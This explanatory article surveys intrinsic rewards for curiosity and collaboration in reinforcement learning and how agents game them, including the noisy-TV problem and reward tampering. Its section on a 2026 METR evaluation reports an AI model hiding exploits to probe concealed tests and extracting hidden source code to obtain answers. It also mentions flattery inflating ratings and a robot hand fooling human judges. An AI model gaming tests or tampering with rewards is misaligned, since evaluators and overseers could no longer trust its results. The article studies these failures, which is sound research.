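# Rewarding AI agents for discovering structure or collaborating, and how such rewards are gamed

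## What an intrinsic reward is and how an agent can game it

An intrinsic reward is a number that an artificial agent earns for something about its own learning, experience or interaction, rather than for success at a task a person has assigned. A robot might earn it by encountering something it failed to predict, and a chatbot by holding a conversation in which both sides learn. The idea is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers have proposed many such rewards, some for surprise or the discovery of patterns, others for working well with a partner. Each reward is a stand-in for the designer's purpose, and training increases the reward even when doing so doesn't serve that purpose.

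### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the environment's current state and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

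A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it fixes the probability of each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return, and training searches for policies with higher value. A language model first learns from internet text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. Here the model is the policy, and the text it produces is the action.

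Success at an assigned task earns the task reward, which much of the literature calls extrinsic reward. It is often sparse. A robot that earns something only when the mug is in the sink may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then training has nothing to work with. The usual remedy is to add a second term at every step:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

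The designer sets the weight β. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated web essay on the hazards of this mixture, lists some common choices for the intrinsic term: the agent's prediction error, the unfamiliarity of the state it has reached, and "empowerment", a measure of how much control its actions give it over future states.

The formula has two different purposes. In one, the intrinsic reward is a temporary aid to exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. The designer wants the mug in the sink, and the bonus for new sights encourages the robot to explore. If the bonus is badly chosen, the designer can see the effect in the task score. The designer can lower β or remove the bonus once the agent has found the task reward, and strange behaviour along the way does little harm if the mug ends up in the sink.

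In the other project the intrinsic reward is the goal itself. The designer wants an agent that understands its surroundings or collaborates well, and any assigned task is only a pretext. An agent can maximise the formula and still understand nothing. With no task score to expose this failure, only a measurement from outside the training or a person's judgment can reveal it. Turning β down does not help, because the agent would have nothing left to learn from.

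### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but misses its purpose. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking.

A well-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The intended goal was to finish the race as fast as possible. To make learning easier, the designers also rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track. Rewarding steps on the way to a goal is called reward shaping. The added reward changed which policy was best, and the trained boat went in circles, hitting the same green blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

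The circling boat's learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a result is even a good sign for someone who designs learning algorithms, since the agent found a new way to achieve its objective. They compare it to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the move was so unconventional that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. It helped to win the game. Move 37 and the boat's circling both came from a search for reward that ignored what people expected, but they differ in how well the reward matched its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and know of no objective way to separate the good from the bad. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward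 discovery, because the aim is to find solutions that nobody foresaw, so a solution's strangeness is not evidence of gaming.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of what he or she really wants. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of when a proxy invites gaming. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Put the other way round, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

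J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, this proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so it is hackable. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no two of the eight possible combinations are reversed in this way, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen. Small changes in the true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. When the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts all rooms equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, that proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above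 the kitchen alone, which is worth more.

The general result is more restrictive than the example suggests. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may also act at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which teaches the agent nothing, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the (discounted) number of times the agent takes that action there. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are those counts, and each reward function has a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide, some small change of policy raises value under one and lowers it under the other. If the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, as the cleaning robot does, there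 are gaps between the points, and Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards always exists.

The definition is very strict. A proxy fails it if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not training would ever come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their practical conclusion. Experiments suggest that reward hacking is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Typically, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

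Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data or human feedback are perhaps best treated as aids to learning rather than specifications to optimise. The same advice applies to intrinsic rewards and favours using them as a temporary aid, but it is hard to follow when the intrinsic reward is the goal.

### Gaming, distraction and tampering

Two failures of a mixed reward can look alike from outside but need different fixes. In proxy gaming, the intrinsic term measures the wrong thing. In the other failure, it measures the right thing, but the bonus is so large that it distracts the agent from its task. *Goal Hijacking* is named after this second failure and illustrates it with an agent that gets a bonus for finding new places in a vast open world. The bonus works as intended, since each place really is new, but the agent never gets round to its main quest. The designer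 has to limit the total bonus for novelty, because measuring novelty better would not help.

Even a small bonus for surprise can draw an agent away from its assigned task. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, either of which will lock behind it. Behind the left door is the task, which gives a reward of 10 when finished and ends the episode (one run from start to end). Behind the right door is a screen of random noise. The noise is unpredictable, so the agent receives a surprise bonus of β at each of the episode's 100 steps. Without discounting, the task gives a total reward of 10 and the screen gives 100β, so watching the screen is more rewarding once β exceeds 0.1, which is 1% of the task reward.

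Discounting changes the threshold but does not remove it. At γ = 0.99, the noise is worth about 63β. If the task gives its reward immediately, watching the noise yields a higher return when β exceeds roughly 0.16. If the task takes 50 steps and earns no bonus on the way, its reward shrinks to about 6 and the threshold falls below 0.1 again. The locks also matter. Without discounting, an agent that could leave the screen at will would watch until the last step that still left time to finish the task, so the bonus would delay the task rather than prevent its completion.

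In principle, a designer can always set the task reward high enough to outweigh the intrinsic reward. *Goal Hijacking* shows that if the intrinsic reward has a maximum per step, collecting it forever is worth at most β times that maximum, divided by (1 − γ). For a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100β. An immediate task reward only has to exceed this figure, but one 50 steps away must exceed about 165β because of discounting. Designers seldom know in advance how many steps success will take or how much intrinsic reward will be available. The essay argues from the formula alone, without experiments, so it shows that distraction can be the best policy but not how often training finds that policy.

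Unlike the open world, the noisy screen both distracts the agent and lets it game the reward. The designer rewarded surprise hoping the agent would explore, but noise is surprising even when there is nothing to explore. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

In reward tampering, the agent raises its reward by altering the process that computes it or the inputs to that process, as when a program overwrites the memory that holds its score. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers tend to assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This assumption is false outside a sealed simulation, because every specification exists somewhere physically, as a function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. They imagine a system that is rewarded for satisfying drivers with its directions. It could earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging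 drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach.

The distinction between tampering and other reward hacking is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the trained hand hovered between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to hold it. They classify this as faulty human feedback, though it could also be called interference with what the judges saw. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the state. This imprecision matters most for rewards that depend on a human partner, because the partner's approval is then the measure of success and everything the agent says affects it.

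### Why understanding and collaboration are tempting goals

A task reward requires someone to define success for each task, but a reward for prediction error doesn't, because the agent can compare what it expected with what it observed at every step in any environment. In conversation, the partner's reactions can similarly serve as a signal in every exchange. Designers also hope these rewards will produce something more widely useful than skill at one game, since an agent that understood its world, or that people could work with easily, should help with tasks its designers never thought of.

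Neither "understanding" nor "collaboration" has an agreed test. "Understanding" might mean that the agent's predictions improve over time (learning progress), that an observation changes its beliefs (information gain), or that it can describe everything it has seen in fewer bits (compression progress). These are competing definitions, and they differ from plain surprise, because a screen of noise keeps prediction error high forever but yields no lasting learning progress. For "collaboration", a designer might measure how much the agent influences its partner, how much control the partner gains over what happens next, whether the pair does better than either would alone, or how highly the partner rates the exchange. An agent can raise that rating through flattery while the joint work gets worse.

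Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes where no such choice arises. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models that scored philosophical arguments did worse than humans. These two tests are a narrow sample, but they are evidence against assuming that a current model can judge success where a program cannot.

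### Gaming in a 2026 model

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that large models trained on internet-scale data still game their objectives and can make existing failures worse. Case studies cannot show how often this happens. The most telling figure comes from June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to measure its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

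METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it scores cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a concealed set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

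These software tasks had explicit rules, so METR could define an illegitimate success. A designer who rewards an agent for understanding has no comparable rule for telling surprises that teach the agent something from those that don't. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the rate of cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

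## Rewards for surprise and novelty

The earliest curiosity rewards treated all surprises alike, whether or not an agent could learn from them. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using an agent's prediction errors directly as its reward, since a bad prediction suggests that there is something left to learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that the noisy-TV problem emerged quickly once the environment contained randomness. Researchers have since found more careful ways to measure surprise and novelty, many of them in response to some version of that problem.

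### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a tally. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s and earns a bonus that shrinks as the count grows:

bonus = β / √N(s)

The bonus is β for the first visit to a state, β/10 for the hundredth and β/100 for the ten-thousandth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also mentions a version that divides β by the number of visits instead of its square root, so the bonus fades faster. Other algorithms count each pair of state and action, so an untried action in a familiar state still earns a bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) traces that version to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008 and notes that such bonuses support mathematical guarantees about the agent's learning.

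Counting only works if states recur. They do in a grid of a few hundred squares, but almost every image on a video-game screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixel, so nearly every count is 1 and the bonus never falls. One solution is to use pseudo-counts, which rely on a statistical model that estimates how common similar images have been. The change in that estimate after each new image determines the bonus. An image the agent has never seen can then have a high pseudo-count and earn a small bonus because it resembles many earlier images.

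The designer still has to decide which observations count as similar. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when an agent could never encounter every possible observation, count-based novelty depends completely on how the designer groups or smooths them.

### Predicting what comes next

A different approach trains a model to predict the next state and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why the model shouldn't predict raw pixels, using the example of an agent watching tree leaves in a breeze. The breeze is so hard to model that no one can predict where each leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high and the agent keeps earning rewards for watching leaves that don't affect it.

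They divide the things that can change an agent's view into those it controls, those it can't control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and those that do neither, such as the leaves. A good description of the scene would keep the first two and ignore the leaves. Their method learns one as follows:

1. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) condenses the current image s_t and the next image s_{t+1} into two shorter lists of numbers, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), called features.
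2. An inverse model uses both lists to guess which action the agent took between the two images. Training adjusts the features to make this guess accurate. The position of the leaves is no help in guessing the action, so training does not favour features that record it.
3. A forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action a_t and predicts the next features. The prediction is written φ̂(s_{t+1}).
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, scaled by a constant η:

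r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, on a map of nine rooms where the only task reward was +1 for finding a vest. Agents that started 270 steps from the vest always learned to find it with a curiosity reward and never did without one. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers did not help. The researchers then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still scored perfectly, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse, though it had managed the task without noise.

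### Imitating a random network

Burda and colleagues instead changed the prediction problem, so that it always has a definite answer. Their method, random network distillation (RND), works in three steps:

1. The designer gives one network random weights and never changes them. This target network turns any screen image x into a list of numbers f(x), which means nothing but is always the same for the same image.
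2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the images the agent has met and learns to reproduce the target's output. Its attempt is f̂(x).
3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor does well on images like those in its training and badly on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new pictures of that digit. The test also showed that, at least on digits, standard training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible image. A predictor that did so would have no error even on images the agent had never seen, so nothing would look new.

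In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, an agent with the RND bonus and no task reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes a later variant that samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, though the paper notes that similar states may have similar distributions in practice.

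### Why the reward from noise never runs out

Suppose an outcome y is partly random, with average μ and variance σ², and a model predicts ŷ. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (μ − ŷ)² + σ²

The first part is reducible uncertainty, because more data moves the prediction ŷ towards μ. The second is irreducible, because no amount of data changes it. For a fair coin scored 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In a corridor with no randomness, the error can fall to zero as the agent learns its way around. If the agent's reward is its prediction error, the coin will therefore become more and more rewarding compared with everything else as the agent learns.

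A coin doesn't trap an agent that counts, because it has only two faces. After 200 tosses the agent has seen each about 100 times, and the bonus has fallen to a tenth of β. Similarly, *How to Stay Curious* reports that counting reliably avoids noisy televisions in small grid worlds. But a screen of white noise can trap the agent. Even a 10 by 10 patch of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 10³⁰, so the agent will almost never see the same one twice. Pathak and colleagues therefore list counting among the methods that fall into the same trap as pixel prediction.

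Burda and colleagues name four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND rules out the second and third because the target's output is never random and the predictor can be the same kind of network. This guarantees only that some predictor could reach zero error. Every frame of white noise is a new image, so how soon the bonus fades depends on how well the predictor generalises from one noisy frame to the next.

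Randomness in the agent's own actions can also act as noise. For comparison with RND, Burda and colleagues built an agent that was rewarded for errors in predicting features of the next observation from the current observation and action. They also used "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the agent's previous action so that it can't memorise a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error stayed high. Its final mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus.

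Without such noise, a reward for prediction error can run out too soon. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then continued its training on the third. The agent couldn't get past an obstacle there and had already learned to predict everything leading up to it. With almost no reward left, its policy got worse, and its average distance through the level fell from about 319 to 98. They loosely compare this to boredom.

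### A television with a remote control

Learned features remove noise that has nothing to do with the agent's actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) compared several kinds of features, including Pathak's and those of a random network, with raw pixels. The study trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in Atari games, Super Mario Bros., 3D mazes, Pong and simulated robots. It reports that the random features typically worked as well as any other.

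In one experiment the agent could change the channel of a noisy television. *How to Stay Curious* says the result shows that Pathak's features are vulnerable to noise that depends on the agent's actions. This doesn't contradict the white-noise test in VizDoom, where the noise neither responded to the agent nor affected it. Because the agent controls the television, the inverse model needs features that record what is on the screen to recognise from two images that the agent has changed the channel, and what appears there next is random.

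*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the same situation using an agent in a maze that contains a valuable goal and a television the agent can control with a remote. An agent that maximises surprise is drawn to the television because it can get an unpredictable result whenever it changes the channel. The paper calls this "couch-potato" behaviour and questions whether it should be called curiosity.

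It defines novelty by how much effort an observation takes to reach. The agent remembers what it has observed during the current episode, and a new observation earns a bonus only if reaching it from the remembered ones would take more than a few steps. Every TV channel is one button press from every other, so switching channels earns nothing. A simulated ant learned to walk from this reward alone, using only the view from its own body.

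This stops the agent from earning bonuses for noise it can produce on the spot, provided that the system estimates distance correctly for images it has never seen. The agent could still earn bonuses for randomness that takes many steps to reach. If the maze contained a machine that opened one of a thousand rooms at random, each room would really be many steps from the last, and the agent could collect a bonus for every one without learning anything about which would come next.

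### The flowers of Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a 1990s role-playing game, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant task reward, such as the badge for defeating a gym leader. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who tried to get an agent through the game with a novelty reward. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images. At every step, it searched the collection for the images most similar to the current one. If none was closer than a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and added the current image to the collection.

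At first this seemed to work, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters combined to produce a steady supply of images unlike any in the collection. Collecting these was much easier than walking to the next town. According to Whidden, the agent earned more reward by standing and looking at the scenery than by exploring further.

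This could have happened even if the flowers and the water had been predictable. Three characters that can each stand on any of 20 squares can form 8,000 arrangements, and each may look different from the rest even if all of them are dull. In principle an agent would run out of new arrangements, whereas it would never run out of prediction errors from a coin, but it could spend much of its training on the arrangements first.

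Whidden raised the threshold, so that an image had to differ more from its nearest neighbour before it counted as new. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. A higher threshold excludes any change that affects only a small part of the picture, whether or not the change is random, so the agent would earn nothing for a discovery that alters only a few pixels. It would still be rewarded for noise that fills the whole screen.

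Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, ran into the second difficulty. Their benchmark tests whether agents can teach themselves to play Game Boy games, and one of their methods also rewards new screens. They found that a new line of dialogue in a familiar text box hardly registered, because the words take up so little of the screen, even though dialogue often explains how the game works. They added a separate reward for new text and mixed the two:

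r = α · r_text + (1 − α) · r_screen

When α is 0, only the look of the screen matters. Some of the agents used an α of 0.75. The addition required someone to know beforehand that words matter in these games and to mark where each game displays them on the screen.

### Settling on one interesting trajectory

The screen reward in *GameBoyWorlds* compares the current image with every earlier one in memory. A fixed random calculation turns each image into a list of numbers z, and the reward is

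r_screen = 1 − max_i sim(z, z_i)

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional to each other. The reward therefore depends only on the closest match, and a screen the agent has already seen earns nothing.

Ashok and colleagues empty this memory at the start of every episode (at most 30 steps) because reinforcement learning works best when the same behaviour earns the same reward throughout training. As a result, a door that the agent has opened a thousand times counts as new in the next episode. The agents often learned a single "interesting" trajectory that led to one highly rewarded change of screen, such as entering a new map, and then repeated it. The new map was a real discovery the first time, and the agent could earn the reward for it again because the memory had been emptied, not because of noise. The same could happen with the memory in *Episodic Curiosity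 through Reachability*, which also covers only the current episode.

Ashok and colleagues train further agents in rounds to get a wider range of behaviour. In each new round, every episode starts with a memory that already contains the screens from all earlier rounds, so an agent earns rewards only for what earlier agents missed. The reward stays stable within a round. The agents regularly discovered things specific to a game, such as how to place a bomb in Bomberman.

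Ashok and colleagues used curious agents to search these games for informative moments, without expecting the agents to finish them. The language model Gemma-4-31B then used those moments to write guides for its own later play. With the guides, its average success on the benchmark's tasks rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. It improved from 72% to 88% on Bomberman Pocket but got considerably worse on some other games, so the screens that were new to the curious agents did not reliably show what the model needed to know.

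### Does a better representation only move the problem?

Dharna and colleagues observe that the trap in Pokémon Red required a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. If the agent's input had shown only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour, this hack would not have worked. But they doubt that changing the input this way would solve the problem in general, since the agent might find new ways to trigger the novelty reward.

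When rewards are based on prediction error, choosing better features does not always solve the problem of noise. Pathak's features dealt with white noise, but the problem returned when the agent could produce noise itself with a remote control. The agent that moved between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge is an even better example. Its own position was random, and it needed to know its position to play the game, so no choice of features could remove the noise without also removing information it needed.

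Rewards based on counting are different, because a coarse enough description does stop false novelty. An agent that registered only which of 200 maps it was on could make at most 200 first visits, and its bonus for each map would fade as it returned. But it could never detect anything else. The designer has to decide in advance which differences matter, and an agent meant to discover things is most useful where the designer doesn't know. Whidden could find the flowers by looking at where his agent was stuck. Dharna and colleagues expect that what is attracting an agent will be harder to identify in more complex problems.

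Another repair leaves the description alone and changes what the agent earns a reward for. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) describes a method that trains several models to predict the next state and rewards the agent where they disagree. With K models f₁ to f_K, whose average prediction is f̄, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σ_i ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

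If each model in the coin example learns from its own n tosses and predicts the share of heads it has seen, the predictions differ by chance, with a variance of 0.25/n. That is 0.0025 after 100 tosses and 0.000025 after 10,000. All the models end up predicting 0.5, so the reward for disagreement disappears, even though each model's squared error is still about 0.25 because the coin is random. The same would apply to the remote control and to the boundary between the two rooms, and it explains the survey's claim that disagreement lets agents explore environments that contain randomness.

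The method still depends on the models' predictions converging. For a coin, the models need to learn only one number, but a large noisy screen has thousands of pixels, and the models will keep disagreeing about it until they learn to predict its average. If the models all make the same wrong prediction, the agent earns nothing for finding the mistake.

Novelty rewards can also mislead an agent when noise is not the main problem. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. They suggest that such moments continue to seem new because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Rewarding disagreement among models would not necessarily prevent this, since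 models tend to disagree about situations they have few examples of, whether or not those situations are worth understanding.

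## Rewards for learning progress and compression

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed dealing with noise by rewarding improvements in the agent's predictions instead of prediction errors. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an early version in which a second network learned to forecast how training would change the predictor's output. Noise pushed the predictor in different directions, but these changes cancelled out in the long run, so the second network learned to predict no change.

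Information gain, learning progress and compression progress each measure improvement differently. They are the most exact attempts to define what it means to discover structure.

### Information gain

Suppose an agent finds a coin that is either fair or two-headed and thinks both equally likely. Information gain measures how far a toss moves these beliefs, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

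information gain = Σ_θ p(θ | x) · log₂ [ p(θ | x) / p(θ) ]

Here θ is a hypothesis, and p(θ) and p(θ | x) are the probabilities the agent gives it before and after observing x. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, and the agent gains 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of only 0.08 bits. Once the agent has seen tails, further tosses give it no reward, although it still can't predict them.

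Caron and colleagues prove a general version of this result, showing that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works. They define the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs (their uncertainty in bits), which gives the same figure when averaged over the possible observations. An exact calculation needs a probability for every possible setting of the agent's model, so they use approximations, including an ensemble of networks like those whose disagreement serves as a reward.

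The guarantee covers only the hypotheses the agent can consider. Schmidhuber gives the example of π, whose digits a very short program can compute. Those digits look random to a learner that only counts how often digits follow one another. (Mathematicians have not proved that the digits pass every such test, but they know of no exception.) This learner would gain nothing from π and would move on without finding the pattern.

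### Learning progress

Measuring learning progress requires only a record of errors, not probabilities. The agent's reward is the amount by which its average error has recently fallen. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, explain why the obvious way to calculate this fails. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when it predicts how a person will react to its voice and 0.1 when it looks at a wall. If it turns from the person to the wall, its error falls by 0.7 and it earns a reward, though it has learned nothing. Turning back would bring a penalty of 0.7, but the systems they criticise chose the action that promised the largest immediate fall in error. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that such a robot would concentrate on switching between activities instead of on the activities themselves.

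Their own system compares errors only within one kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself:

1. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers for its sensor readings and motor settings. At first, all of them belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the system splits it in two at the point that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
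3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors.
4. Learning progress in a region is the average of about 25 errors as it stood 15 predictions ago, minus the same average now.
5. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress, and occasionally acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that responded to sounds. One range of sounds made the toy move randomly, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot had to predict that distance. It tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which were easy to learn, and later on those that made it stand still. It rarely chose the random ones. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the more complicated situation, in which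 the toy stood still, about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. The advantage was mainly speed, since the final errors in a typical run were close (about 0.09 and 0.096).

Even after averaging, the error in a region of pure noise drifts up and down by chance, so the robot measures apparent progress there about half the time. In this experiment, the effect was too weak to keep the robot exploring there.

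Rewarding learning progress also helps when something is predictable in principle but the robot can't learn to predict it. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for prediction errors and keeps running fast into a wall because it can't predict the bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of the wall and its own body. A robot rewarded for progress would eventually stop hitting the wall, because its predictions don't improve.

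### Compression progress

A learner can also reduce its errors on past data by memorising them. Compression progress is designed to give no credit for this. A compressor is a program that stores data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities, as video compression does when it records only what changes between frames. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done up to time t + 1, and let p(t) be its compressor at time t. The reward given by Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, is then

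r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

where C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to encode h with compressor p. The agent tests the old and new compressors on the same history, so it can't earn a reward just by moving to easier data, as the robot did when it turned to the wall.

The cost C has two parts:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

When a compression score counts both the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to encode the data with it, a more complicated model is worth having only if it saves more bits in the data than it adds to the model. If the score left out the model's bits, a model that stored the whole history would look perfect.

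Suppose an agent stores a sequence of 1,000 alternating bits (010101...). Before it notices the pattern, it needs about 1,000 bits to store the sequence in full. Afterwards it can store an instruction such as "write 01 five hundred times", which might take 20 bits. The agent is rewarded once for saving about 980 bits. It gets no further reward for this pattern, because the old and new compressors then both contain it.

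If the 1,000 bits come from tossing a fair coin, the agent can do no better than copy them. Whatever compressor it uses, fewer than one in 500 sequences of that length can be shortened by even 10 bits. Memorising the tosses moves the 1,000 bits from the data to the model and saves nothing. A reward for surprise would instead give the agent about 1 bit per toss for as long as the tossing continued. Many sequences are partly regular. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the sequence can be compressed to about 470 bits, plus a few to state the bias, so the agent is rewarded with roughly 520 bits for finding the regularity and nothing for the remaining randomness.

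Schmidhuber also gives a version of the cost that adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time, so that halving the time lowers the cost as much as saving one bit. An agent could then earn a reward for finding a quicker way to calculate something it already knew.

Under this formula, an agent can earn more by making the same discovery later. Suppose the alternating sequence continues for a million bits. An agent that spots the pattern after the first 1,000 earns 980 and almost nothing after that. If it spots the pattern only at the end, it earns nearly a million, because the formula subtracts nothing when the current compressor handles new data badly. Discounting would make waiting less attractive, but Schmidhuber advises against it. In his basic scheme a separate algorithm improves the compressor, so the agent can't refuse to learn, but it can influence the order in which it meets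 data and clues to the data's pattern. The secret-key objection in the next section relies on this.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber claims that people have the same drive and that it underlies science, art and humour. In his theory, the fewer bits a person needs to encode an observation, the more beautiful they find it, and it interests them while that number is falling. A face close to the average of those they have seen takes few bits to encode, so they find it beautiful, but it becomes boring once they have learned all the regularity in it.

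Schmidhuber's main example from science is Newton's law of gravity, a simple rule that shortens the description of many observations of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity then explained many of the deviations from Newton's predictions, which compressed the record further. Schmidhuber thinks that artists and comedians do something similar when they combine familiar things in a way that reveals an unnoticed regularity, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts did separately. Unlike a scientist, who can state the regularity, someone looking at a painting may only feel that something has become simpler.

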